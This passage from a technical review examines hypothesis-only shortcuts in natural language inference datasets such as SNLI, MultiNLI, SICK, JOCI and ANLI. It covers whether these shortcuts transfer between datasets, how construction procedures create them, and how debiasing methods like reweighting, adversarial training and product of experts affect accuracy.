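SICK also has a fair number of wrong labels. *MonaLog* (2019) reports that researchers rechecked 3,016 SICK pairs and changed 409 of the labels (13.6%). They chose those pairs partly because they suspected problems, so the rate for the whole dataset may be lower. Random label errors pull an AUC towards 0.5, so if the errors are unrelated to the wording of the hypotheses, the cues are somewhat more predictive on SICK than 0.625 suggests.

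Belinkov and colleagues' ordinary full model, trained on SNLI, scored only 25.6% on SICK, which is hard to explain. Random guessing or always answering "entailment" would score higher, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis got 54.5% with a very similar network also trained on SNLI. A mistake in matching up the labels could produce such a low score, though there is no direct evidence of one. Any error in the SICK evaluation may also have affected the hypothesis-only classifier.

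On balance, the evidence favours Zhang and colleagues: SNLI's shortcuts are predictive on SICK, but too weak to raise accuracy above a high baseline. This is an inference, because neither paper gives both metrics for the same classifier. Rerunning Belinkov and colleagues' classifier on SICK and reporting how many pairs of each label it gets right would test it directly.

Their conclusion holds up better for two other targets. If their classifier had kept as much of its advantage on MPE as it did on SICK, it would have scored about 46%. It scored below the baseline of 42.4%, so SNLI's cues probably carry over less well to MPE than to SICK. In DPR the two labels are equally common, so uninformed guessing and the majority baseline both give 50%, and a score below that is no evidence that the cues help. DPR's hypotheses often come in pairs that differ only in which noun replaces a pronoun, so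 vocabulary learned from photo captions is unlikely to distinguish them.

### How strong the evidence is

Zhang and colleagues report averages without confidence intervals, but one can estimate how much of each result might be due to the particular examples in the target. If a classifier is only guessing, the standard error of its AUC for one label is

√((n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂))

where n₁ is the number of examples with the label and n₂ the number without it. For contradiction, SICK's rarest label, this comes to 0.008. The observed average is 0.125 above chance, at least 15 times as much. SICK's makers derived many of its pairs from the same captions, so the examples are not independent and the true error is larger. It would have to be many times larger to put the result in doubt.

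The misleading result on JOCI is only 0.041 below chance. If the test used 2,200 pairs, a tenth of them with the label in question, the standard error would be 0.02, and a deviation of this size would be borderline significant by the usual standard. JOCI has about 30,000 pairs, and the part that Zhang and colleagues used may well be large enough to rule out sampling error. It is less clear how much the result varied between the five runs, since a small network can learn a somewhat different mix of cues each time.

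An average of 0.459 can also hide a substantial reversal for one label, for instance if two labels are at 0.5 and the third is at 0.376.

Converting JOCI's five ratings to three labels may also contribute. If hypotheses with contradiction cues mostly got the rating "technically possible", one step above "impossible", the conversion would associate those cues with the neutral label. Repeating the test with only the pairs rated 1, 3 or 5 would show how much this matters. Until then, "not predictive on JOCI" is a safer description than "misleading".

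Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' BERT model, which saw whole pairs, scored 50.1% on JOCI, about seven points below the majority baseline. The model was trained on SNLI, whose cues are nearly neutral on JOCI by Zhang and colleagues' measure, and the label frequencies and the conversion could lower the score even if the cues had no effect. The low score should therefore not be attributed to misleading shortcuts.

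The evidence also covers very few datasets. The two sources are closely related, and AUCs exist for only two targets that were built differently, both of them judged datasets. The shortcuts are predictive on only one of these, so the construction category alone does not predict the outcome. The only results for recast datasets are Belinkov and colleagues' accuracies, which cannot distinguish the three outcomes on a dataset like SPR. A general claim about judged or recast datasets would need many more pairs of datasets.

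### Later tests with stronger models

Both groups used networks that are small by later standards, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the SICK or JOCI tests with a pretrained language model as the hypothesis-only classifier. The 2026 check on *SEA-NLI* used models with 27 billion parameters, but it had no source dataset, so it did not test whether shortcuts carried over. Three other papers train stronger hypothesis-only classifiers on one dataset and test them on another.

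*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) provides the cleanest comparison. For its dataset, ANLI, people wrote hypotheses for a given premise and label while a model tried to classify them. If the model answered correctly, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the other two. The test sets contain only examples that fooled the model and that other people confirmed. They have equal numbers of each label, so accuracy can be compared directly with a chance level of 33.3%.

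They then trained RoBERTa on hypotheses alone:

| Trained on | ANLI round 1 (%) | ANLI round 2 (%) | ANLI round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI, matched / mismatched (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 | 71.8 | 62.0 / 62.0 |
| ANLI | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 | 47.0 | 51.9 / 54.5 |

The cues from SNLI and MultiNLI do not help on ANLI. The classifier's score is indistinguishable from chance in the first and third rounds. In the second round, which has 1,000 test examples, it is about 2.6 standard errors below chance, which is some evidence that the cues are misleading there. The classifier trained on ANLI beats chance in every round, so ANLI's hypotheses contain cues, but not the ones that work on SNLI and MultiNLI. Belinkov and colleagues thought they had found this pattern on SICK, but here unequal label frequencies cannot explain it.

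The cues do carry over in the other direction. The classifier trained on ANLI scores 47.0% on SNLI and over 50% on MultiNLI, well above their majority baselines. This is probably partly because ANLI's training data, unlike its test data, includes examples that the model had answered correctly, and ordinary artifacts can remain in those. Whether a shortcut carries over can therefore depend on which dataset is the source, and even on how that dataset's training and test parts differ. Because ANLI is an elicited dataset, the results also show that two elicited datasets need not share their cues.

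Shortcuts learned from human-written examples can work even better on examples written by language models. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on human-written SNLI hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses that GPT-4 had written for the same task. A simpler Naive Bayes classifier gained even more, from 64% to 82%, so the effect does not depend on a powerful model. GPT-4 evidently used many of the same cues as the crowd workers, and used them more consistently. Classifiers trained on one machine-written dataset also did much better on the other machine-written datasets than on SNLI, so these datasets share some cues that are less useful on human writing.

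The most recent example is *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025), which draws sentence pairs from papers in psychology, engineering and public health. A program found adjacent sentences where the second began with a linking phrase, labelled each pair by that phrase ("However" meant "contrasting", for instance), and then deleted the phrase. It made neutral pairs from sentences that were not adjacent. Human annotators then labelled the pairs, and the benchmark kept only those whose human and program labels matched.

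The benchmark has no training data of its own, so Shaik and colleagues trained their models on similar sentence pairs from computer science papers. When shown only the second sentence of each pair, RoBERTa had an average F1 of 54.6%, and SciBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on scientific text, had 56.5%. Both scores are more than double the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among the benchmark's four equally common labels. With both sentences, each model scored about 78%. Shaik and colleagues concluded from this difference that their benchmark has no hypothesis-only artifacts, but the difference shows only that the first sentence helps.

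In one of the benchmark's examples, a sentence reporting that the effectiveness of a rating system "has not been explored" still reads like the second half of a contrast after "However" is removed. This suggests that some of the information comes from wording of this kind. Such cues carried over from computer science to three unrelated fields. But the same procedure produced the training data and the benchmark, so the result doesn't show whether the cues would carry over to a benchmark built differently.

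Repeating the 2019 tests with a pretrained model might change the JOCI result more than the SICK one. On SNLI, RoBERTa's hypothesis-only accuracy of 71.8% is less than three points above that of Poliak and colleagues' 2018 network, so the older classifiers had already found most of the cues in its hypotheses. On MultiNLI the difference is 6.5 points, though RoBERTa had the advantage of training on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues' small network may therefore have missed some of MultiNLI's cues, and using them could raise or lower its AUC of 0.459 on JOCI.

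## Why datasets share some shortcuts and reverse others

SNLI's shortcuts predict the labels in SICK but not in JOCI, although SICK and JOCI are both judged datasets that draw on photo captions. The causes are more specific features of how each dataset's sentences were produced, starting with the instructions writers received.

### The writing instructions

If the instructions cause the habits, new writers who follow them should produce the same cues. Proebsting and Poliak ran a version of this test by giving SNLI's instructions to language models, which wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. An earlier version of the study, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, reports how hypothesis-only BERT classifiers scored on each other's data, where guessing would score about 33%.

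| Trained on hypotheses by | SNLI workers (%) | Llama 2 (%) | Mistral (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifier trained on the crowd workers' hypotheses does better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on the crowd workers' own. The lists of give-away words suggest that this is because GPT-4 repeats itself far more. In SNLI, "sleeping" points to contradiction but occurs in only about 3% of contradictions, and the other give-away words are rarer still. GPT-4 uses "sleeping", "cat" and "alone" in the same way. "Outdoors" points to entailment in both datasets and occurs in roughly 18% of GPT-4's entailed hypotheses, and "swimming" occurs in about a third of its contradictions. More of GPT-4's hypotheses therefore contain a cue that the classifier learned from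 SNLI. The repetition also explains why a Naive Bayes classifier limited to ten words exceeds 60% accuracy on each machine-written dataset but barely beats the majority baseline on SNLI.

Classifiers trained on Llama 2's or Mistral's hypotheses do much worse on SNLI than on other machine-written text. Some of the cues they learn are writing habits that SNLI's crowd workers didn't share. About 70% of Mistral's contradictions contain "The" with a capital letter, and 37% of its entailed hypotheses contain "There", but neither word strongly indicates a label in SNLI.

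The BERT classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses is an exception, since it scores nearly as well on SNLI (65%) as on Mistral's hypotheses (68%). A Naive Bayes classifier with the same training data gets only 51% on SNLI. BERT can probably generalise from "swimming in a pool" to other activities that rule out the one in the photo, while Naive Bayes uses only word counts from its training data.

Some of the models' give-away words come straight from the instructions. The instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption, and "There" and "outdoors" became entailment give-aways for both GPT-4 and Mistral. The example of a false caption was "The pets are sitting on a couch", and "The", "sitting" and "couch" became contradiction give-aways for Mistral. "Couch" is also one of the most frequent contradiction give-aways in SNLI. The crowd workers may have borrowed it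 from the example too, though a couch is also an obvious choice for a false caption when a photo shows people outdoors.

This experiment cannot isolate the effect of the instructions, because the models wrote about the same captions as the crowd workers and may have seen SNLI during training. The models' hypotheses share few words with SNLI's for the same caption and label, and Proebsting and Poliak read thousands of them and concluded that they were not paraphrases. But a model could have learned SNLI's general style without copying any sentence.

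Better evidence comes from having new people write examples based on different texts. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues had professional annotators follow MultiNLI's writing procedure with sentences from Wikipedia. They also gave the annotators regular feedback and discouraged patterns such as making entailed hypotheses shorter. Even so, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. A hypothesis-only RoBERTa classifier trained on these 8,500 pairs scored 57.9% on new pairs of the same kind and 52.2% on MultiNLI. One trained on a MultiNLI sample of the same size scored 56.8% on MultiNLI, so most of the advantage over guessing carried over.

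*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) repeated the procedure with other crowd workers and with premises from news articles and Wikipedia. RoBERTa trained on 2,750 MultiNLI pairs scored 46.5% on the news hypotheses and 50.4% on the Wikipedia hypotheses, against majority baselines of 38.1% and 35.5%. These appear to be hypothesis-only scores, since the same training data gave 79.0% and 61.3% when the model was also given the premises. The two experiments show that the writing task reproduces many of the same cues with new writers and new source text.

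### The source text

The premises influence which words become cues. SNLI's captions describe activities, as Poliak and colleagues point out, so saying that the person is asleep contradicts most of them, but it is less useful against a government report. Bowman and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on 8,500 MultiNLI pairs drawn only from government documents. It scored 63.7% on that genre but 53.9% on MultiNLI as a whole, so some of its cues were specific to government prose. However, a classifier trained on the same number of pairs drawn from all genres did only three points better on MultiNLI as a whole, so most of the useful cues did not depend on the genre.

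Two datasets can share source text without sharing cues. MPE uses captions from the same photo collection as SNLI, but its hypotheses are simplified versions of existing captions, not sentences written to fit a label. Each caption describes either the same photo as the premises or a different one. The words in MPE's hypotheses are only weakly associated with its labels, and SNLI's cues do not seem to work well on MPE.

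JOCI provides a more direct comparison because the part on which Zhang and colleagues tested SNLI's shortcuts takes its premises from SNLI. *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, which introduced JOCI, compares two sets of hypotheses for the same 2,976 premises, one written by SNLI's crowd workers and one generated by a program. People rated both sets on the same five-point scale. A regression model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the ratings for the human-written hypotheses and 0.27 with those for the generated ones. Without the features that measure similarity between premise and hypothesis, the correlations fell to 0.16 and 0.20, respectively. Similarity was more strongly linked to the label for the human-written hypotheses than for the generated ones, even though the premises were identical.

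### The making of SICK and JOCI

Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) introduced SICK in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models* to test models that build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words. They started with different people's descriptions of the same image, changed the sentences by rule, and had people judge the resulting pairs. In one contradiction, which the JOCI paper quotes, the first sentence states that no biker is jumping in the air and the second describes a lone biker doing so.

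SICK's rules evidently included inserting a negation. Negative words identify 86.4% of its contradictions, a far higher share than one would expect from people describing pictures. SNLI's cues probably work on SICK because SNLI's crowd workers often used negation to contradict a caption, and SICK's makers seem to have done so systematically. SICK's annotators only supplied labels, and by then the rule had already linked negative words to contradiction.

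Negation may not explain the whole effect, however. In the biker pair as quoted, the negative word is in the first sentence, which a hypothesis-only classifier is not given. Suppose that this is true of half the contradictions with negation, so that 43% of all contradictions have a negative hypothesis, and make the generous assumption that no entailment or neutral pairs do. Negation alone would then give an AUC of 0.72 for contradiction, 0.54 for entailment and 0.57 for neutral, an average of 0.61. Even so, that is slightly below the 0.625 that Zhang and colleagues measured. Either negation appears in the second sentence more than half the time, or SICK and SNLI share other cues. Testing the SNLI-trained classifier on only the SICK pairs without negative words would help to settle this.

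JOCI's hypotheses came from a program. For the part with SNLI premises, it worked as follows:

1. It extracted simple statements from a large archive of news articles.
2. It turned them into templates by removing details and replacing specific names with general words such as "person". One template for "book" is "person borrow ___ from library".
3. It chose templates that were typical of a concept, and added category statements such as that a book is a publication.
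4. It took a noun from the premise and put it into a template for that noun.

Three people then rated how likely each hypothesis was, given the premise, and the median rating became the label. The researchers removed about a quarter of the hypotheses because annotators marked them as making no sense.

This procedure is unlikely to produce SNLI's cues. The program generated each hypothesis before it was labelled, so it could not use negation to make a contradiction or add a purpose to make a sentence neutral. It also used general words regardless of the label, whereas in SNLI they point to entailment. For example, it paired a caption about a lady dressed in denim with "People are made of the denim", which the raters called impossible. This plausibly explains the near-chance AUC, but no one seems to have tested it by counting SNLI's give-away words by label in JOCI.

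JOCI can still have shortcuts of its own. Most of its hypotheses based on category statements received one of the two extreme ratings, presumably because such statements tend to be plainly true or false. A classifier could learn that "X is a Y" sentences are rarely neutral, which it would not learn from hypotheses written for SNLI.

### Changing how people produce the pairs

Bowman and colleagues also changed the writing task but kept the same source and pool of annotators. In one version, annotators read a whole paragraph before writing. In two others, they edited prefilled text, which was a copy of the premise in one version and a similar sentence from Wikipedia in the other. The table gives the accuracy of hypothesis-only RoBERTa classifiers, each trained on 8,500 pairs.

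| Training hypotheses | Accuracy on the same kind of data (%) | Accuracy on MultiNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sample | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Written from a sentence | 57.9 | 52.2 |
| Written from a paragraph | 48.3 | 47.0 |
| Edited from a similar sentence | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Edited from the premise | 40.4 | 39.4 |

Editing the premise had the largest effect. An annotator could contradict a sentence about promoting deaf people's right to a collective space by changing "promote" to "demote", without adding "no" or "never". Negative words largely stopped predicting the label, and no equally strong cue replaced them. Noisier labels cannot explain the 17.5-point drop in hypothesis-only accuracy on the same kind of data, because full models lost only about two points. Practice may have contributed, since the annotators did the tasks in sequence and had received more feedback by the later ones.

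The classifier trained on edits of a similar sentence scored 5.6 points higher on MultiNLI than on its own validation set. That set may have had only about 300 pairs, so part of the difference could be chance. But 50.7% on MultiNLI is far above guessing, so the edited hypotheses still contained enough of the usual cues for a model to learn them. Models trained on a new dataset can therefore still learn older datasets' shortcuts, even if the new dataset has a low hypothesis-only score.

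These changes made the datasets less useful as preparatory training. Bowman and colleagues trained RoBERTa on each dataset before training it on SuperGLUE, a set of eight other language tasks. It averaged 72.2 with the ordinary written hypotheses, but 70.3 or less with any of the alternatives. Builders who want training data therefore have a reason to keep the procedure that produces the most artifacts.

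Vania and colleagues paired existing sentences automatically instead of having people write hypotheses. One method searched news or Wikipedia for sentences similar to a given one. The other took pairs of Wikipedia sentences that a program had matched across languages and machine-translated the foreign sentence into English. Crowd workers then labelled the pairs. The classifier trained on MultiNLI, which had beaten the majority baseline on both sets of written hypotheses, scored between 33.3% and 38.4% on the three paired datasets.

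Those scores are all below the majority baselines. But the labels were unevenly distributed, so the 33.3% expected from random guessing is a fairer comparison, and with about 220 test pairs in each dataset, none of the scores is clearly above it. Since the written and paired sentences came from the same kinds of text, this is the most direct evidence that writing sentences to fit a label makes MultiNLI's cues carry over.

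Automatic pairing introduced a different shortcut, which was word overlap between the two sentences. Vania and colleagues measured overlap as the number of distinct words the sentences share, divided by the total number of distinct words across the two. In the written news data, overlap averaged 24% for entailed pairs and 18% for the others, while in the paired news data it averaged 47% for entailed pairs and 22% to 23% for the others. The selection rules favoured pairs with many words in common, and nearly identical sentences usually entail each other. The researchers had expected the rules not to create strong links with the labels, because the rules played no part in assigning labels. A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect word overlap, because measuring it requires both sentences.

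### Negation in ordinary English

Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the patterns they studied should exist at all or are "some kind of nature". Negation is the best candidate for a natural pattern. In Bowman and colleagues' MultiNLI sample, 407 of the 461 appearances of "no" are in contradictions, and 94% of the hypotheses in which Mistral used "not" are contradictions. Negation is apparently an easy way to make a sentence false, even for writers with different source texts and different employers.

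Anyone can contradict an English sentence by negating it, but the writing task determines how often they need to. The association between negation and contradiction is therefore stronger in some datasets than in others. In hypotheses that professional annotators wrote about Wikipedia sentences, only 65% of the uses of "no" are in contradictions. The ten words that most often give away GPT-4's contradictions include no plain negative word, because GPT-4 tended to invent an incompatible activity instead.

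Measuring how much of the association between negation and contradiction exists outside writing tasks requires contradictory sentences that no one wrote to contradict each other. In one example from Vania and colleagues' paired data, a man's contemporaries "heavily criticised" his work in the first sentence and "recognized and admired" it in the second, and neither sentence contains a negation. The near-chance scores on these datasets are too imprecise to show that negation is an unreliable cue in natural pairs. "No" occurs only 461 times in 8,500 MultiNLI hypotheses, so even a perfect rule based on that word would add only a few points to a classifier's accuracy. Counting negative words by label in the paired data would be more informative.

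### How a cue comes to point the other way

Most of the causes so far explain why a cue is present in one dataset and absent in another, but some cues, such as sentence length, reverse. In SNLI and MultiNLI, neutral hypotheses tend to be longer than entailed ones. Vania and colleagues report average lengths for each of their training sets and for a MultiNLI sample.

| Dataset | Entailed | Neutral | Difference |
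|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sample | 9.7 | 11.0 | +1.3 |
| Written, news | 12.1 | 12.4 | +0.3 |
| Written, Wikipedia | 11.1 | 11.6 | +0.5 |
| Paired by similarity, news | 23.2 | 23.3 | +0.1 |
| Paired by similarity, Wikipedia | 12.8 | 13.1 | +0.3 |
| Paired by translation, Wikipedia | 18.6 | 16.0 | −2.6 |

In the translation data, longer hypotheses are more often the entailed ones. The difference is about nine times its standard error, so it is not a sampling accident. A model that had learned from MultiNLI to treat a long hypothesis as a sign of neutrality would be misled here. The pattern is possibly due to how a program matches sentences, since it rarely matches two long ones unless one is a translation of the other, while short ones are easier to match by mistake, but Vania and colleagues do not test this. The small differences in the written datasets also show that the same writing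 task does not reproduce every cue equally well.

*SEA-NLI*, a benchmark about Southeast Asian cultures, has the same reversal in hypotheses written by a language model. Like WANLI, a 2022 dataset, it combines machine-generated text with human checking. Its makers told GPT-5.2 to avoid many known artifacts, including contradicting a premise simply by adding "not", using words such as "might" in neutral hypotheses, and repeating much of the premise in entailed ones. Hypotheses for the same premise could differ in length by at most four words.

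Even so, the entailed hypotheses tended to be the longest and the neutral ones the shortest. A rule that predicted labels from this pattern had an F1 of 51% before filtering and 39% on the benchmark's "normal" part afterwards, compared with about 33% for random guessing. The ban on repeating the premise may be responsible, since paraphrasing often takes more words. If so, an instruction meant to remove one shortcut strengthened another, which runs in the opposite direction from SNLI's.

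Filtering examples against a model can reverse a cue more directly. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "never" and 80 of them are contradictions. A model that labels all 100 as contradictions gets those 80 right. If the builders keep only the examples the model gets wrong, the remaining 20 are all entailed or neutral, and "never" now indicates that an example is not a contradiction. Real models also use the premise, so the reversal is usually incomplete. ANLI's test sets contain only examples that a model got wrong, which may explain why cues from SNLI and MultiNLI predicted labels slightly worse than chance in its second round. ANLI's writers could also see when the model was right, and may have learned to avoid the obvious cues.

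SEA-NLI filtered its data in a similar way, discarding every pair that either a simple word-based classifier or a DeBERTa model already trained for NLI labelled correctly. Only 2.07% of the 23,712 pairs survived the first round. GPT-5.2 then rewrote the rejected pairs, which went through the filter again. This filtering should make any cue that DeBERTa relied on less predictive, or even misleading.

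Running a classifier trained on SNLI on the benchmark's hypotheses before and after filtering would show whether the filter removed SNLI's cues or reversed them. The benchmark's hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29% cannot show this because they come from prompted language models instead.

The JOCI result is harder to explain, because no one filtered JOCI against a model. Zhang and colleagues used 6,375 of its pairs, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain why MultiNLI's cues have a below-chance AUC. Variation between training runs could explain it, as could the conversion of five ratings into three labels. The program's templates could also have attached some of MultiNLI's cue words to the wrong labels, but there is no direct evidence of which words.

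## What happens when the shortcut is removed from a model

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a source dataset's cues also predict the labels in a target dataset, but not how much those cues affect a full model's score there. To measure that effect, researchers train the same full model with and without debiasing, which changes the training so that the model relies less on a shortcut, and compare the two scores on the target. If debiasing lowers the score, the shortcut was helping the model on that target, and if debiasing raises it, the shortcut was hurting it.

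Debiasing also changes which examples the model learns most from and how often the model gives each answer. Both changes can affect the score on a target benchmark with unequal label frequencies, but this reasoning assumes that debiasing only removes the shortcut.

### Reweighting the training examples

Zhang and colleagues gave each training example the weight

w = 1 / P(y | h)

where P(y | h) is the probability of the example's label y given only its hypothesis h. They estimated this probability with BERT, training it on nine tenths of the data at a time and using it to predict the labels of the remaining tenth.

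Suppose 100 training hypotheses contain "never", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are entailed and 10 are neutral, and the estimates match these proportions. Each contradiction gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each entailed or neutral example gets 1/0.1 = 10. Each label then has a total weight of 100, so "never" no longer favours any label.

The proof that this works in general treats the biased dataset as a selection from a balanced one, in which the cues in the hypothesis are unrelated to the label. Each pair has an intended label that depends only on those cues, and a pair enters the biased dataset only if its intended label matches its true one. Under these assumptions, P(y | h) is the probability that a pair was selected. Dividing by this probability undoes the selection, much as pollsters give extra weight to people from groups that rarely respond.

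The proof also assumes that everything a hypothesis reveals about its label is an artifact. On a dataset such as SPR, where knowing that experts are sentient gives the answer, reweighting would suppress real knowledge too. Reweighting also can't supply missing examples. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. Each of those examples gets a weight of about 1, and the phrase still predicts the label.

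Very small probabilities cause a different problem. If the true value is 0.01 and BERT estimates 0.001, the weight is 1,000 instead of 100, and a few such examples can dominate the training. Some of them may simply have the wrong label. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a smoothing term ε:

w = 1 / ((1 − ε) P(y | h) + ε)

No weight can now exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the estimates of 0.001 and 0.01 give weights of 91 and 50, so the error matters much less. But this also weakens the debiasing. With ε = 0.1, the contradictions with "never" weigh 1.22 each and the other examples 5.26, which leaves contradictions with 48% of the total weight, well below the original 80% but still above a third.

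### How reweighting changed the scores

Zhang and colleagues applied the weights to DIIN, a neural network that reads both sentences. The table gives DIIN's accuracy before and after reweighting with ε = 0.1, and what their hypothesis-only AUCs imply about the source's shortcuts on each target.

| Trained on | Tested on | Shortcuts on the target | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | predictive | 62.0 | 57.8 |
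| SNLI | SICK | predictive | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| SNLI | JOCI (part) | nearly neutral | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | predictive | 68.5 | 64.2 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | predictive | 56.7 | 58.4 |
| MultiNLI | JOCI (part) | slightly below chance | 41.2 | 48.8 |

The losses between SNLI and MultiNLI are what one would expect if the full model had been using cues that the two datasets share. A general decline in the model's ability at NLI is a less likely explanation, because reweighting raised the SNLI-trained model's accuracy on SNLI's hard examples from 73.8% to 76.0%, while lowering it on the easy ones from 93.5% to 87.3%.

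Zhang and colleagues attribute the MultiNLI-trained model's gain of over seven points on JOCI to the removal of misleading cues. That is plausible, but the SNLI-trained model also gained two points on JOCI, where SNLI's cues were nearly neutral. Something other than the removal of misleading cues must explain that smaller gain, and may have contributed to the larger one.

### The unexpected gains on SICK

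Both models improved on SICK, even though the shortcuts are predictive there. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that a model deprived of the shortcut learns more about meaning, which outweighs what it loses. The improvement on SNLI's hard examples supports this explanation, but there are reasons to doubt that it accounts for the gains on SICK.

With ε = 0.1, reweighting removed very little of the shortcut, so it could have little effect on the full model. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the reweighted MultiNLI data had an AUC of 0.594 on SICK, compared with 0.608 before reweighting. Smaller values of ε (0.02 for MultiNLI and 0.01 for SNLI) brought the AUC on SICK down to about 0.50. With these values, the full models were only about half a point more accurate on SICK than without reweighting.

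Differences this small may also be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues averaged their hypothesis-only results over five runs but do not mention doing so for the full models. The SNLI-trained model scored 52.6% on SICK with no smoothing, 48.3% with ε = 0.001 and 52.7% with ε = 0.01. A gain of one or two points is hard to interpret when neighbouring settings differ by about four.

A third explanation is that reweighting made the models answer "neutral" more often, which is the right answer for 57% of SICK. This could raise accuracy even if the models were no better at identifying how two sentences are related. Suppose the MultiNLI-trained model changed 1,000 of its answers from entailment or contradiction to neutral. If 340 of the old answers were right and 500 of the new ones are, the model gains 160 correct answers out of 9,840, or 1.6 points, which is about the gain in the table.

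Accuracy for each label would show whether this happened. Shuffling the weights among examples with the same label would be another useful control, because it would keep the uneven weighting but break its connection with the cues. Without these checks, the SICK results are only weak evidence that the model learned meaning better.

### Training against a hypothesis-only classifier

Belinkov and colleagues' toy dataset is a cleaner test because it contains only one shortcut, the "c" added to every entailed string in the training data. The premise is always "a" or "b". In training, for example, "a" entails "ac" but does not entail "b".

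Their remedy starts from a different objective. An ordinary model learns p(y | P, H), the probability of the label given the premise P and the hypothesis H. Belinkov and colleagues instead want to maximise p(P | H, y), the probability of the premise given the hypothesis and the label. Someone who sees "ac" and "true" must work out whether the premise was "a" or "b", and the "c" does not help. By Bayes' rule,

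log p(P | H, y) = log p(y | P, H) + log p(P | H) − log p(y | H)

They treat the middle term as a constant, assuming that premises and hypotheses are unrelated unless one knows the label. SNLI violates this assumption because its workers wrote each hypothesis about a particular caption, but the assumption makes the problem manageable. The objective becomes the ordinary one minus log p(y | H), which contains the same probability that Zhang and colleagues use in their weights.

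Subtracting a fixed estimate of that term would not affect what the model learns. Belinkov and colleagues therefore let a hypothesis-only classifier share the full model's hypothesis encoder, the part that turns the hypothesis into a list of numbers. Three adjustments happen during training:

1. The full model predicts the label from both sentences and adjusts all its parts to do this better.
2. The hypothesis-only classifier predicts the label from the encoder's output and adjusts its own final layer to do this better.
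3. The encoder receives the hypothesis-only classifier's correction with its sign reversed, and so adjusts to make that classifier worse. This step is called gradient reversal.

Two settings control how strongly the third step counts. On the toy dataset, when the settings were weak, the model kept relying on "c" and still scored 50%. With strong enough settings it scored 100%, so the method can completely remove a single-letter shortcut.

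The results on real data were much less clear. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent, a network that encodes each sentence separately, on SNLI. The adversarial method improved its accuracy on 9 of 12 target datasets, mostly by less than two points. The largest gain was 6.5 points on SPR. With stronger settings, the model gained 11.0 points on SICK but lost 2.2 on JOCI.

The settings for the adversarial method were chosen separately for each target, using that target's development data. This makes harm hard to detect, because if debiasing hurts on some target, the search will tend to pick the weakest setting, which barely changes the model. A small gain therefore does not show that the shortcut was unhelpful. On MultiNLI, for example, the adversarial method gained between one and two points, while Zhang and colleagues' reweighted model, which used the same settings for every target, lost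 about four.

Belinkov and colleagues' second method pairs hypotheses with randomly chosen premises and trains the encoder not to reveal the label for those pairs. It produced much larger gains, but on fewer targets. The table compares four of its five gains with the majority baselines that Poliak and colleagues reported for the same datasets.

| Target | Ordinary model (%) | Random-premise method (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
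|---|---|---|---|
| Add-one RTE | 66.2 | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| SPR | 52.5 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| SICK | 25.6 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| FN+ | 50.9 | 57.0 | 57.5 |

All four scores are within two points of what a model would get by always giving the most frequent answer. The version that did best on Add-one RTE scored only about 35% on SNLI, close to guessing. It had evidently learned almost nothing from SNLI, yet its score on Add-one RTE rose by 17 points. When some labels are more frequent than others in the target benchmark, a model can therefore score higher by changing how often it gives each answer. The adversarial method's gain on SPR, from 52.5% to 59.0%, may have the same cause.

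### A repeat with corrected code

Another weakness of the adversarial method's gain on SICK is that it started from an accuracy of 25.6%, about half that of Zhang and colleagues' SNLI-trained model before reweighting. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, including Belinkov, later found several faults in the earlier study's code. Some affected how the network combined word representations and added up its errors, and some target datasets had lost examples during preparation.

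With these faults corrected and a smaller network, the ordinary model scored 54.1% on SICK. Debiasing by the earlier approach lowered its accuracy to 49.8%, whereas the original study had reported a gain. In the repeat, debiasing raised accuracy on four of the 12 targets and lowered it on eight. SPR again had the largest gain, from 41.3% to 51.5%.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues list identical scores for the adversarial and random-premise methods on every target, so one column is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which method the scores belong to. But the corrected baseline does not depend on either method and is enough to discount the original 11-point gain on SICK.

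### Products of experts

Later work mostly uses a gentler approach. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) argue for changing how a model connects suspicious features with the label rather than deleting those features from its representations, because words such as "not" also carry meaning the task requires.

They first train a biased classifier, for instance on hypotheses alone, and then freeze it. Next they train the main model as its partner. For each label, they multiply the two probabilities and rescale the results to add up to 1:

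combined(y) ∝ biased(y) × main(y)

Training adjusts only the main model, to make the combined prediction correct. At test time, the main model is used alone. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (2019) independently developed related ways of combining the two models, and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models at once. The general name for the technique is product of experts.

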